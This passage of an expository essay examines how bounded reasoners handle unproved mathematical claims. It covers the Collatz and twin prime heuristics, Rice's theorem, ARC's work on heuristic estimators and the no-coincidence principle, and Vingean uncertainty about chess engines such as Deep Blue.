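By contrast, nobody has been able to prove that every digit of pi is equally common in the long run, or even that there are infinitely many 7s. Eurasia Review's *Pi* reports that in April 2026 the mathematician Michael Kleber recorded a census of all ten trillion possible strings of thirteen digits, the last of which turned up about 294.4 trillion places into pi. A fair ten-sided die would need about 305 trillion throws on average to produce them all, so pi looks ordinary here. But the census covers only strings of one length in a finite stretch of digits, so it doesn't prove either claim. Nor is it enough to know that pi never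 ends or settles into a repeating pattern. The article gives the example of 0.101001000..., where each run of zeros is one longer than the last, which also never ends or settles into a repeating pattern but contains no 7s.

The Collatz conjecture is a similar case. It is the claim that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. From 5, the sequence runs 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Computers have confirmed the claim for every starting number up to more than 10^20, but the general claim is still open. Evans (2026), in *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture*, quotes Paul Erdős as saying, "Mathematics may not be ready for such problems."

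No amount of checking can cover every case of the Collatz conjecture, and the same is true of Goldbach's conjecture. A search would eventually find any counterexample to Goldbach, but it might never confirm one to Collatz. A computer could detect a sequence that enters a loop avoiding 1, but if the sequence grew without bound, the computer would keep calculating forever.

A weaker general claim may be easier to prove. In a September 2026 manuscript listed on ProofAtlas, a website for computer-checked mathematics, Lech Mazur claims that at least some fixed fraction of starting numbers in the Collatz problem reach 1 within about 10.46 times the natural logarithm of the starting number, counted in steps. A proof checker has accepted the formal version, but the site still marks the review of the result as open. Even if the result stands, it does not cover the starting numbers outside that fraction.

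A general question can be hard even when it doesn't involve infinitely many inputs. A program that takes no input has only one run, but we can still ask whether that run ever stops. The six-state Busy Beaver problem is to find the longest time that a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, can run before halting if it has six states and two tape symbols. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, solving it requires solving a Collatz-like problem, because of a machine called Antihydra discovered in June 2024. In effect, Antihydra starts from 8, repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, and halts if the odd numbers it has met ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers came up as randomly as coin flips, it would almost certainly never halt, but nobody has proved that it never does. The upper limit on the computing resources S needs doesn't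 help here, because it depends on the assumption that the computation finishes.

### Rice's theorem

We might still hope for a general method that takes any program and works out whether it has a given property. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that there is no such method. His theorem covers every property of what programs compute, so long as some programs have the property and others lack it. (It doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as its length, which anyone can check.)

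The proof uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no program can decide, for every program P, whether P eventually halts. Suppose we had a checker that recognised every correct sorting program and rejected all others. We could then decide whether any P halts:

1. Write a program Q that, given a list, first runs P and ignores the result, and then sorts the list by the insertion method above.
2. If P halts, Q gets to the second stage and always returns an ordered list, so Q is a correct sorting program. If P never halts, Q never returns anything, so it isn't one.
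3. The checker's answer about Q therefore settles whether P halts. Turing proved that nothing can do this for every P, so there is no such checker.

The same construction works for other properties. If a program that never returns anything lacks the property, we replace the insertion method with some program that has it. If a program that never returns anything has the property, we use a replacement that lacks it and reverse how we interpret the answers.

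Rice's theorem means that any method of proof will fail or never finish on some programs. We can still prove a great deal about particular programs, especially ones written to make the proof easy, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the three-line proof about insertion.

Questions with a time limit matter more for a bounded agent. We can always find out whether P halts within t steps by running it for t steps, but there is no general way to find out much sooner. If a checker always answered in far fewer than t steps, a program would have time to run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicted, so the checker would be wrong about that program. No program can separate the theorems of arithmetic from the refutable sentences for the same reason. So for some programs, running them is about the best anyone can do.

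### Why less information can cost just as much

High-level facts carry less information than low-level ones, which may be why they take less computation to learn. The usual measure of information is entropy, introduced by Claude Shannon in 1948, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify something. A number from 000 to 999, with every value equally likely, has an entropy of about 10 bits. Its last digit has 3.3 bits, and whether it is even or odd has 1 bit. In general, f(x) never has more entropy than x for any function f, because identifying x also identifies f(x), though f(x) may not be enough to identify x.

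The inequality holds for every f, so we can't use it to identify which coarse facts are easy to compute. For example, the last digit of 123,457^1000 and the 2,546th digit, in the middle, each have an entropy of 3.3 bits before we do any work. We found the last digit in a minute, but nobody knows a comparable shortcut to the middle one.

A commenter on *What is Abstraction?* (Wentworth, 2019), an essay on how simple models describe complicated systems, gives an example using a DNA sequence written as a string of letters. The commenter applies MD5, a procedure that scrambles any text into a number of fixed size, and asks whether the number is prime. The answer is a single bit, yes or no, but finding it requires every letter of the sequence, because changing any letter would produce a very different number.

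A deeper problem is that entropy summarises a reasoner's credences but can't explain why thinking changes some of them much faster than others. The number 123,457^1000 has only one possible value, so for a logically omniscient reasoner both the number and its last digit have zero entropy. We got 3.3 bits only by using the credences of somebody who had not done the calculation.

We can sometimes learn a general fact about a computation's output by simplifying the input and carrying out every step on the simplified version. *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*, a 2022 research note, counts a simplified description as good if throwing away detail before a step gives at least roughly the same result as throwing it away afterwards. In multiplication, keeping only the last digit meets this test exactly. We can multiply 57 by 38 to get 2,166 and keep the 6, or we can keep the 7 and the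 8 from the start, multiply them to get 56, and keep the 6. Keeping only a middle digit doesn't work, because a middle digit of the product depends on many pairs of digits from the two factors and on whatever carries over from the right.

The leading digits of a product depend mostly on the leading digits of the factors, so we can estimate them from those digits alone, though small errors can build up over many steps. If we round 123,457 to 123,000, the logarithm method gives 5,090 digits for the 1,000th power instead of 5,092. Knowing only how many digits a number has is not enough to find how many digits its power has. A six-digit number is at least 10^5 and less than 10^6, so its 1,000th power could have anywhere from 5,001 to 6,000 digits.

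*Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras*, a follow-up to the 2022 note, describes the idea as far from new. It fits most of the facts above that take little computation to establish. In the sorting proof we kept only "the list so far is in order", and each insertion preserved that. In the search for the largest ending we kept only "the best so far is at least 489", which stays true once it is true. Chomp fits less well, because the strategy-stealing argument compares two ways of reaching the same board instead of following a simplified version of the search step by step. So the condition identifies one large source of such general facts, but not the only one.

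### Which questions a summary can answer

In *What is Abstraction?*, Wentworth starts from a detailed model and a set of questions, which he calls queries. An abstract model keeps the information that bears on those queries and throws away everything else. For a gas in a box, the temperature, the volume and the number of particles are enough to answer questions about pressure, though they are no use for finding a particular particle. On this view a simplified description is valid for some questions and invalid for others. Here is how that works for the facts in this section:

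| What the reasoner keeps | Questions it settles | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The power ends in a 1 | Is it even? Does 5 divide it? | Does 3 divide it? |
| The customers come back in order of surname | Is Adams ahead of Baker? | Which of two Smiths comes first? |
| The first player can force a win at Chomp | Who wins if both play perfectly? | Which square should she eat? |
| One of the three-digit endings is 489 | Is the largest at least 400? | Is the largest above 900? |

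Some of the open questions also take little computation to answer, but they require a different summary. The digits of 123,457 add up to 22, so it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. All its powers also leave a remainder of 1, so 3 does not divide the answer.

Wentworth objects that, under his own definition, anything counts as an abstract model of anything if we may choose the queries after we have the summary, because we can pick whatever questions it happens to answer. His later essay *Public Static* therefore requires an efficient way to know which queries a model can answer, without working each one out in full detail. The proofs above meet this requirement. One proof about last digits covers every product of whole numbers, and anyone who has it knows in advance that it helps with questions about divisibility by 5 but not by 3.

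Counting only the information in a summary ignores how much computation it takes to extract an answer. The short expression "123,457^1000" contains all the information about every digit of the result, so by this measure it answers a question about the 2,546th digit as well as one about the last. A reader of the first essay raised the same problem by asking about a summary encrypted with a key that is extremely hard to find. Wentworth replied that he had assumed unlimited computing power, and that he expected a similar idea to work if the usual probability theory were replaced with one for limited reasoners. For a bounded reasoner, we must also require that she can extract the answer from the summary with the time and methods she has.

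The useful boundary between general and exact facts depends on who is reasoning. Once we fix a list of possible outputs, we can count how many share a property. But the reasoner's earlier thinking determines what is on the list, and her methods determine which facts she can reach before she runs out of time. A player who knows the copying strategy can find the winning move on a square Chomp board with almost no work, while one who knows only the strategy-stealing argument knows that she can win but still has to search for the move. Until a new method was discovered in 1995, mathematicians who wanted the millionth hexadecimal digit of pi had to compute the 999,999 before it.

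## How do mathematicians estimate what they cannot yet prove or compute?

Most mathematicians are confident that the decimal expansion of pi contains infinitely many 7s, although nobody has proved it. For some unproved statements they can predict numbers, such as how many primes of a certain kind lie below one million. They usually do this by treating something fixed, like the list of primes, as if it were random, and then correcting for any structure they notice. The argument behind such a heuristic estimate, unlike a proof, can fail when somebody notices more structure.

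### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved the prime number theorem, which implies that about 1 in ln n of the whole numbers around a large n are prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Around one million, about 1 in 14 are prime. A reasoner who has not tested n can therefore give "n is prime" a credence of 1/ln n, and give nearly the same credence to "n + 2 is prime".

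If she knows of no connection between the two, she can multiply the credences and get 1/(ln n)² for the pair. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives this default its name. We presume that P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) until someone points out how A and B are related. Summing 1/(ln n)² over the numbers up to one million gives about 6,247 pairs.

But n and n + 2 are related. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if n is prime then n + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. For two unrelated numbers, the probability that neither is a multiple of 3 is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. For n and n + 2, it is only 1/3, because n must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. We multiply the estimate by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4 to correct for this. The same calculation gives 15/16 for the prime 5 and 35/36 for 7, and the factors for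 larger primes approach 1. The product of all the factors, including the 2, is about 1.3203.

| Method | Twin prime pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| Independence alone | 6,247 |
| Independence, corrected for divisibility by every prime | 8,248 |
| Actual count | 8,169 |

The first estimate is 24% too low and the second is 1% too high. If the pairs came up by chance, we would expect the count to vary by about 90 in either direction, so the second estimate's error of 79 doesn't suggest that we have missed anything.

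The expected number of twin prime pairs grows without limit as we go further out. If we also presume that different pairs are independent, there are infinitely many with probability 1. This is not a proof, and Christiano and colleagues show that the same reasoning can fail badly. Independence alone also predicts about 6,247 pairs of primes below one million that differ by 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The probability of 1 for twin primes accounts for bad luck but not for the possibility that the presumption of independence is wrong.

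### Fermat's equation and the case of cubes

Overlooked structure is not always that easy to find. Fermat's last theorem says that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Suppose we don't know the theorem and want to estimate the number of solutions for cubes. Let a be the larger of the two numbers on the left.

1. For a given a, there are a possible values of b, and a³ + b³ always lies between a³ and 2a³.
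2. That range contains a³ whole numbers, and about 0.26a of them are cubes.
3. If a³ + b³ is no more or less likely to be a cube than other numbers in the range, the expected number of solutions is a × 0.26a/a³ = 0.26/a.

The sum of 0.26/a over all a grows without limit, though very slowly. With small adjustments for rounding, we should expect about one solution with a up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to one million. For fourth powers, the same steps give about 0.19/a². The sum of these terms is finite, and so small that Christiano and colleagues get only a 2.8% chance of any solution. They get 0.14% for fifth powers and 0.005% for all higher powers combined.

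Andrew Wiles completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, so the estimates correctly favoured no solutions for fourth powers and above. They were wrong for cubes, which also have no solutions. Leonhard Euler published a proof of this in 1770, and later mathematicians filled a gap in it.

The estimate for cubes missed a connection between solutions of different sizes. If a³ + b³ = c³ and a is greater than b, then some algebra shows that

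[b(2a³ + b³)]³ + [c(a³ − b³)]³ = [a(a³ + 2b³)]³.

A single solution would thus produce a much larger one, which would produce a larger one still. Euler's argument instead derives a smaller solution from any given one. Positive whole numbers can't keep getting smaller forever, so no solution exists. The estimate was based on treating the chance of a solution at each size as independent, but whether solutions exist at one size depends on whether they exist at others.

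The corrections for fourth powers are much smaller. Christiano and colleagues check the case a = 6 by hand, which lowers their estimate from 2.8% to 2.3%. A solution whose numbers share a common factor can be divided by it to give a smaller solution, and allowing for that lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Two further corrections, for uneven spacing and for remainders on division by 5, raise it to 2.2%.

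A bettor who fully trusted the estimate for cubes would have bet everything that a solution exists. She should instead leave some probability for structure that nobody has noticed. Suppose she gives a 10% credence to some hidden reason why cubes never work, and then a computer finds no solutions with a up to one million. Without a hidden reason, the chance of finding none would be about 5%, since we expected three solutions. Her credence in a hidden reason should therefore rise to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05), or 69%.

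Euler also conjectured that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power. Here the simple estimate predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988 by finding a counterexample, and Roger Frye then found the smallest one: 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

### Pólya and Gowers on believing without proof

The mathematician George Pólya studied this kind of reasoning in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954). One of his rules is that if A implies B, learning that B is true makes A more credible, especially if B had seemed unlikely. This follows from ordinary probability, because P(A given B) = P(A)/P(B) when A entails B. A credence of 0.3 in A rises only to 0.33 if P(B) was 0.9, but to 0.75 if P(B) was 0.4. The rule is useful in mathematics only if the reasoner is allowed to be unsure of B before checking it, so it requires the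 relaxed coherence of Good and Hacking.

Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, follows Pólya and applies the idea to Goldbach's conjecture. Computers have checked the conjecture for even numbers up to 4 × 10^18, but he doesn't regard this as the best evidence, because some patterns in number theory fail only at enormous numbers. He is more impressed by tables of how many ways each even number can be written as a sum of two primes. A random model of the primes, corrected for small divisors as in the twin prime estimate, predicts about twice as many ways for even multiples of 3 as for other even numbers, and the tables show, for example, 7 ways for 96 and 4 for 92. The model's more detailed predictions also match the tables closely. This success is much stronger evidence than a long list of cases in which the conjecture holds, because a general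 model that makes many precise predictions could easily have been wrong.

Gowers's argument about pi has two steps. If the digits were biased in the long run, there would be a reason, and almost any reason he can imagine would produce a bias within the first million digits. He admits that the second step is weaker. The number e^(π√163) looks like a whole number because its first twelve decimals are all 9s, but the thirteenth is a 2. Advanced number theory explains why it is so close to a whole number. However, that pattern starts immediately and later stops, whereas a bias in pi would have to start after trillions of ordinary digits.

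The first step relies on what Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. In his view, when mathematicians call an unproved statement "probably true", they are mainly judging whether there is likely to be a reason for it. He limits the principle to natural statements. It needs some such limit because the chance that fifty random digits would match the first fifty digits of pi is 1 in 10^50, yet nobody thinks those digits need a special explanation. Gowers spends much of the paper on what makes a statement natural, which is hard to define exactly.

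### What a heuristic estimator should do

Christiano and colleagues want to formalize these arguments, as formal logic formalized proofs. A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. A heuristic estimator would be an efficient program that takes a formal expression for a number and a set of formal arguments, and returns a best guess at the number. It doesn't have to find the arguments. To estimate whether a statement is true, we can give the estimator an expression that equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise.

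*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how an estimate should change as proofs arrive, using the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 through 120. With no information about the twenty digits, the estimator should guess 4.5 for each, or 90 in total. A proof that the first digit is 5 should raise the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 should bring it back to 90. Once the estimator has proofs for all twenty digits, its estimate should equal the true total, 78.

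The 2022 paper lists six properties that an estimator should have:

- Constants: its estimate of a number written out explicitly, such as 2, is that number.
- Linearity: its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
- Respect for proofs: a proof that X is at least 0 can be turned into an argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments it has.
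- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- Presumption of independence: if no argument connects X and Y, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y.

A program that computed every expression exactly would have all six, because the exact value of XY is always the product of the exact values. But it would handle only computations that finish, and would take as long as running them. Achieving all six efficiently is harder, and in 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that did.

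One simple candidate for an estimator takes the midpoint between the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound that anyone has proved, but this rule violates linearity. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 but we can't prove which. Exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four add up to 1. If all we can prove about each product is that it is 0 or 1, the midpoint rule estimates each at 1/2, and the estimates add up to 2. A more elaborate candidate tracks the correlations identified in its arguments, but it often returns "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

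The 2024 paper adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Write G(Y | Π) for its estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. Then the requirement, which the paper calls iterated estimation, is

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

Before the estimator sees the proof about the first square root, it should expect its later estimate of the total to be 90, the same as its present one. If it expected 91, its present estimate should already be 91. The error in one estimate should also not be predictable from another estimate. If it were, we could use the second estimate to improve the first.

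An estimator could meet the first requirement trivially by treating questions about its own estimates as a special case. Christiano and colleagues therefore also try an external test, which requires the estimator's errors to average zero over a specified collection of problems and to be uncorrelated with chosen predictors. They find an estimator that passes this test for the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers, with three particular predictors. For the average product of several correlated bell-curve variables, they prove that even a linear estimator that passes is #P-hard to compute, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check.

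### Selected arguments

A critic can object that an estimate depends on which arguments someone happened to notice or chose to mention. In the square root example, the first digit is a 5 and the fourth is a 9. An advocate who presents proofs of only these two digits, both correct and relevant, moves the estimate from 90 to 95, although the true total is 78.

Christiano and colleagues expect that valid arguments will sometimes make even an ideal estimate worse, and that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find them. They reply that a precise standard would still clarify which arguments are valid and how much each should count. In cases such as twin primes, where a large revision would astonish number theorists, they also want some version of the standard argument to keep the estimate close to its present value, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.

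It seems right that an estimate should depend on what the reasoner has worked out so far, since any bounded agent's credences do. The selection of proofs is a more serious problem. A person who knew that an advocate had chosen the two proofs would suspect that the other digits were low, but the six properties do not require an estimator to account for the selection.

The critic may also doubt that a general method exists. Mathematicians use one random model for primes and another for powers, and they judge informally when each applies. Christiano and colleagues agree that existing precise rules would also accept bad arguments. They propose to collect many convincing informal arguments, keep some of them secret, and test whether a proposed estimator gives the expected answers on those. They sampled from a list of 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could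 find a convincing informal argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. But this estimate reflects how convincing they found the arguments, not how often such arguments turn out to be right. A logical inductor would not settle the matter either. If such arguments kept giving good predictions, an efficient trader who bet on them would profit until the inductor's prices took them into account, but this would not show what makes the arguments good.

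### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

A more limited question is whether every sufficiently surprising fact has a short explanation that a program can check. Eric Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center, turns Gowers's principle into a precise conjecture about circuits. The center, which also produced the 2022 paper, studies how to explain the behaviour of neural networks.

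A reversible circuit shuffles strings of bits, so different inputs always give different outputs. We call a circuit on strings of 3n bits special if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random shuffle would send each to an output ending in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024. We would expect this to happen about a thousand times, and the chance that it never happens is about 1 in 10^445. Some circuits are special for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

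The conjecture is that there is an efficient checking program with two properties:

- For every special circuit, there is some reasonably short piece of advice that makes the program accept it.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes the program accept.

"Efficient" and "reasonably short" mean that the running time and the length of the advice grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The program may accept some circuits that are not special, as long as they are rare. If the conjecture required the program never to accept such a circuit, it would imply NP = coNP. Most computer scientists doubt that equality, which would mean that whenever a puzzle with quickly checkable solutions has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none.

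An earlier version of the conjecture considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but a checker could nearly always recognise those by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation. The present conjecture is unproved, and Neyman suspects that the usual axioms of mathematics don't settle it. Neyman also reports that in experiments with small special circuits, the reason for the property was obvious on inspection, but this is weak evidence about large circuits. A sceptic, in the notes *refuting NCP*, expects the principle to hold for many compressible systems for uninteresting reasons, but not in general.

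Some coincidences are due to chance. Jacob Hilton, another researcher at the center, points out that ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten of them should occur by chance. On this view, a coincidence needs explaining when it is too unlikely given the length of its description. This test would replace Gowers's judgement of naturalness with a measurement.

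### Estimating an average without sampling

We can estimate a program's average output by running it on random inputs and averaging the results. This requires no understanding of the program, and the mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of runs. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Neyman and colleagues conjecture that an estimator working from the program's structure could do at least as well in the same time, given a suitable explanation that is at most roughly as long as the program. To prevent the explanation from simply containing the answer, they require the estimator to do well on average over many related questions.

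The two methods can give very different estimates from the same runs. Suppose a program takes n-bit inputs, a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0, and it returns 1 on the first hundred inputs tried. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. The proposed estimator would return 100/2^n, because it counts the hundred observed 1s and leaves the estimated average of the other outputs at 0. This would be far too low if the program always returned 1. The proposal therefore relies on something like the no-coincidence principle, under which a program that always returns 1 must have a short explanation for doing so, and that explanation would raise the estimate to 1.

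In 2025 the Alignment Research Center reported methods that compete with sampling on several random problems, such as finding what fraction of directions satisfy a set of random inequalities. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, beat sampling at estimating the average output of a class of neural networks over random inputs. Each layer of such a network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The weights were random but known to the estimator.

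Wu and colleagues' method starts with a summary of the inputs' distribution and works out approximately how each layer changes it, without running any input through the network. The summary consists of averages, variances and correlations, and sometimes higher-order quantities that measure departures from a bell curve. In a wide network, most of the correlations the method leaves out are small. But a unit's correlation with itself doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so the method treats such repeated terms separately. When the researchers removed this treatment, along with another correction, the error stopped falling with width.

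For a network n units wide, sampling takes on the order of n²/ε² steps to reach a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes on the order of n/ε². The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, curves given by polynomials, and a target ε² no larger than about 1/n². They tested it on networks 256 units wide, using a different standard curve:

| Hidden layers | Best methods compared with sampling at equal computing cost |
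|---|---|
| 2 | Error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | Error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order quantities |

The new method's advantage over sampling is especially large for rare events. With N samples, sampling does worse than a guess of zero when an event's probability is below 1/N. In networks with four hidden layers, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the new method had a relative error under 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. In the current software, some minor operations take up most of the running time.

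Random weights contain little deliberate structure, so they are a good case for presuming independence. Once training changes the weights to make the network perform a task, the guarantees no longer apply. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on samples. They expect that an estimator for trained networks will need a record of the training to identify the structure it created.

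## Why can a player's victory be more certain than its moves?

Wu and colleagues could estimate a network's average output because they knew its weights. Predicting who will win a chess game can require much less knowledge. Someone who barely knows the rules can be almost certain that a strong chess program will beat her, although she has little idea which moves it will play. She can be this confident because the program chooses its moves in order to win.

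### Deep Blue and its builders

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost 4–2 to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997 (Arbital, *Deep Blue*). The rematch score was 3.5–2.5. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), three of the computer's builders, credit the win to several factors, including a chip designed for chess search, many processors working in parallel, and a complex evaluation function.

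In outline, a chess program such as Deep Blue searches through sequences of moves and replies, and its evaluation function scores the position at the end of each sequence. The program then plays the move that secures the best score against the strongest replies. According to AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today*, Deep Blue examined 100 million to 200 million moves a second.

Deep Blue's builders had designed all of this, but they could not work out its moves in advance. As Arbital points out, anyone who could name Deep Blue's move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, and nobody on the team was that good. But they knew it would play to win, because they knew how it chose between moves.

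Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure of a capable agent's actions but confident of their result. The term is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

### A random player with the same probabilities

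In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who played about two games of chess a year, imagines assigning a probability to each legal move Kasparov might make in any position. A computer then picks its moves at random with those probabilities, so in any position his forecast of the computer's next move is the same as his forecast of Kasparov's. Yet he expects to beat the computer easily and to lose badly to Kasparov.

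Arbital's version uses Deep Blue and a random player called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, as White does at the start of any game, and the observer gives each a probability of 5%. Her probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that the moves she labels "5%" are played 5% of the time. (Calibrated people can differ in how much they know. Someone who gets nine of ten yes-or-no questions right at 90% confidence knows more than someone who gets eight right at 80% confidence, but both are calibrated.) RandomBlue draws its move from the same 20 probabilities, so the observer is equally unsure of both players' moves.

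Her reaction to a surprising move also depends on who makes it. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she expects the rest of the game to go worse for her than before, but if RandomBlue makes the same move, she expects to win sooner. Arbital concludes that her probabilities for an agent's moves do not include everything she believes about the consequences of those moves.

### Two moves, one of which wins

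This seems to conflict with the law of total probability, which gives a player's chance of winning as a sum over the available moves:

P(win) = the sum of P(the player makes the move) × P(win, given that the player makes it).

Two players with the same probability of making each move are sure to have the same chance of winning only if the second factor is also the same for both, and it usually isn't.

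Suppose there are two legal moves, A and B, and exactly one of them wins. The observer can't tell which, so she gives each a credence of 0.5. A chess engine finds the winning move 95% of the time, whichever it is. A second player chooses between the moves by tossing a coin.

| | Engine | Coin tosser |
|---|---|---|
| A wins and the player chooses A | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| A wins and the player chooses B | 0.025 | 0.25 |
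| B wins and the player chooses A | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| B wins and the player chooses B | 0.475 | 0.25 |

Both players choose A with probability 0.5, as the first and third rows show. But if the engine chooses A, the probability that A wins is 0.475/0.5 = 0.95, while if the coin tosser chooses A it is still 0.5. The law of total probability then gives

- engine: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.95
- coin tosser: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

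If the observer picks A herself, she also wins with probability 0.5. The same move wins with probability 0.95 when the engine has picked it, because the engine's choice is evidence about the move. If she could see the engine's choice before making her own, she should copy it. Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, calls this endorsement. We endorse a process if we would adopt its conclusions once we knew them. His essay *Vingean Agency* gives an example. Bob thinks Alice knows everything he knows and more, and he knows she wants cheese. When she turns left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left.

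A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* suggests treating the whole subject as a matter of unequal information, and the probabilities fit this view. If a friend peeks at a covered coin before betting on it, we may be unsure whether he will bet on heads or tails but almost certain that he will win. In chess, however, the observer and the engine see the same board, and the engine has only computed more of what follows from it.

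I. J. Good had already applied dynamic probability, which changes through thought alone, to chess in *Dynamic Probability, Computer Chess, and the Measurement of Knowledge* (1977). With unlimited computing power, a player would know whether any position was won, drawn or lost. A real player has to use probabilities that change during analysis, even though the position stays the same. The observer's credence in A changes in the same way in the two-move case, except that the engine has done the analysis for her.

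### Why a surprising move can be bad news

We can calculate the effect of a surprise in the same way. Say the observer gives a 4% credence to the claim that a certain queen sacrifice wins. The engine would play the sacrifice 90% of the time if it won, and 0.1% of the time if it didn't. When the engine plays it, her credence that it wins becomes

(0.04 × 0.9) / (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.001) = 0.97.

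A random player that made this sacrifice just as often, about 3.7% of the time, would leave her credence at 4%.

Yudkowsky writes that the more a superior player's move surprises him, the more confident he becomes that the player will win. This depends on the player rarely blundering. If a weaker opponent finds half of the winning queen sacrifices but also gives away the queen by mistake in 5% of positions like this one, the same calculation gives only a 29% chance that the move is a winning sacrifice, so it is still more likely to be a blunder. Nor can every possible move raise the observer's confidence, because her present credence in the engine's victory must equal the average of her credences after each move, weighted by how likely she thinks each move is. If the unlikely moves raise her credence, some of the likely ones must lower it a little.

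### Multiplying the guesses over a whole game

The two-move calculation resolves the conflict for a single choice, but a complete game raises a harder problem. A complete game is a list of moves, and anyone who knows the rules can tell who won from the final position. Suppose the observer assigns Deep Blue and RandomBlue the same move probabilities in every possible position, and would play the same way against both. Multiplying the probabilities along each list then gives every complete game the same probability against either opponent. To be coherent, she would have to expect the same results against them.

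Suppose Deep Blue has sacrificed its queen and needs three exact moves to win. The observer doesn't understand the combination, so she gives the right move a probability of only 20% each time. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.8% chance of completing the combination. That figure is correct for RandomBlue, but she doesn't believe it of Deep Blue.

So her credences violate the probability axioms. Arbital and *Expected Creative Surprises* both in effect acknowledge this when they say that the example is possible only because the observer is not logically omniscient. She has far too little time to list the possible games and bring her guesses into line with her forecast. As long as the two conflict, she has good reason to rely on the forecast, because it can draw on evidence of how well Deep Blue plays, whereas her guesses about single moves mostly reflect how well she plays.

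### Knowing the search and knowing the record

Evidence that a program will win can come from the way it works. Deep Blue's builders knew that it searched an enormous number of lines of play and compared them by how good their final positions were for its own side. This suggests that its moves will tend towards winning, but it doesn't establish that they will be good enough, since the program had the same aim in 1996, when it lost.

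A program's record of results can be grounds for expecting it to win, even for someone who doesn't understand how it works. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) uses the example of an imaginary grandmaster, Mr. G, who is strong but not a contender for the world title. Yudkowsky's own chess is too weak to distinguish Mr. G's moves from Kasparov's, so in any position he would predict the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction that the game will probably end in a win for Kasparov.

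Chess players measure this with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If a player's rating is d points higher than the opponent's, the expected score in one game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. After each game, the ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual score and the expected one. The calculation uses only results, so someone who has never seen either player's moves can do it.

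| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

An expected score isn't quite a probability of winning. A player could score 0.91 on average by winning 91 games in 100 and losing nine, or by winning 82 and drawing 18. (Good had an interest in this problem as well. *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List* includes a 1955 paper on grading chess players.)

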